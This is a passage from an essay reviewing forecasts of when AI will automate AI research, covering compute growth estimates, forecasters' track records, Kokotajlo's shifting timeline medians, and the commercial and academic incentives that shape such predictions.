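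They do not rule out an earlier start. They think partial loops are plausibly happening already, for example when a model creates better training data for the next one. They are much less certain about full loops, because the automation of AI research has just begun and nobody knows when obstacles will slow it down.

Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute also shows how far AI could go without a full loop. Each year, better chips multiply effective compute by about 1.5, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Combined, that is growth of about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. People directed the research behind this growth for a decade, and if it continued for three more years, effective compute would be 1,000 times higher. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know how much more capable that would make AI.

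In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones, which would leave people doing the open-ended part of research for longer. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. This claim is mostly about the wider economy, but it could also apply to AI companies, since handing research over to AI is partly an organisational decision.

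OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though companies may set targets they expect to miss. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher even sooner.

Political decisions could change all of these dates. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a 2026 appeal from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. The employees write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they ask the US government to help develop ways to pace that automation. Rules that delayed only the automation of research would make the assisted route more likely. A general pause would also delay general AI, so it might not change which comes first.

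### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in late 2025 about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, by solving five of 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, so the advance was smaller than it sounds. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

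The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) calculated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. By November, the group thought that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

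Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts show how much the predicted dates have moved. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the early medians, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the automated-coder forecast.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | General AI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | General AI | 2028 |
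| August 2025 | General AI | End of 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Shifts this large are a reason not to rely heavily on the latest date, even though it is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes. The November revision is based mainly on METR's report, which gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate for the overall pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own effect could be as small as about 1.2 times, well below the central figure of 1.7. An effect that small would probably be far less surprising.

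TheZvi makes the opposite complaint, that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier because the companies had already described what was happening. But the slower view looked reasonable in 2025, when Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that departed from existing trends. The acceleration since then may be such a departure, though the prediction has not been settled.

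Forecasters' track record so far covers predictions of benchmark scores and the pace of progress. It is a poor guide to how well they can predict when people will stop directing AI research, because no leading company is known to have reached that point. Experts who underestimated AI's programming scores may also be underestimating how soon AI will choose good research projects, but programming scores can rise quickly while people still choose the projects.

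### Interests

Several of these forecasters could gain from being believed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, points out that Anthropic published its June essay while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, is harsher about the company's later announcement that it had delayed training its next model. The announcement came 11 days after the shares began trading, and nobody outside the company could check the original date. But the newsletter accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic also described it in a securities filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

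Commercial interest may distort forecasts of speed more than forecasts of who will be in charge. Predicting rapid progress makes a company look like a good investment. But if the company also predicts that it will soon lose its say over its own research, it may frighten customers and invite regulation, so it has some reason to emphasise that people will keep setting the direction.

Academics have incentives too. Participants in Field and colleagues' study said that universities reward criticism and that an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies. Some of the disagreement between academics and company staff may therefore come from who works where rather than from what company staff have seen.

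The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause or a substantial slowdown in AI development, and early forecasts make its case more urgent. However, it moved its forecasts later when progress seemed slow. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported in January 2026 that the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034.
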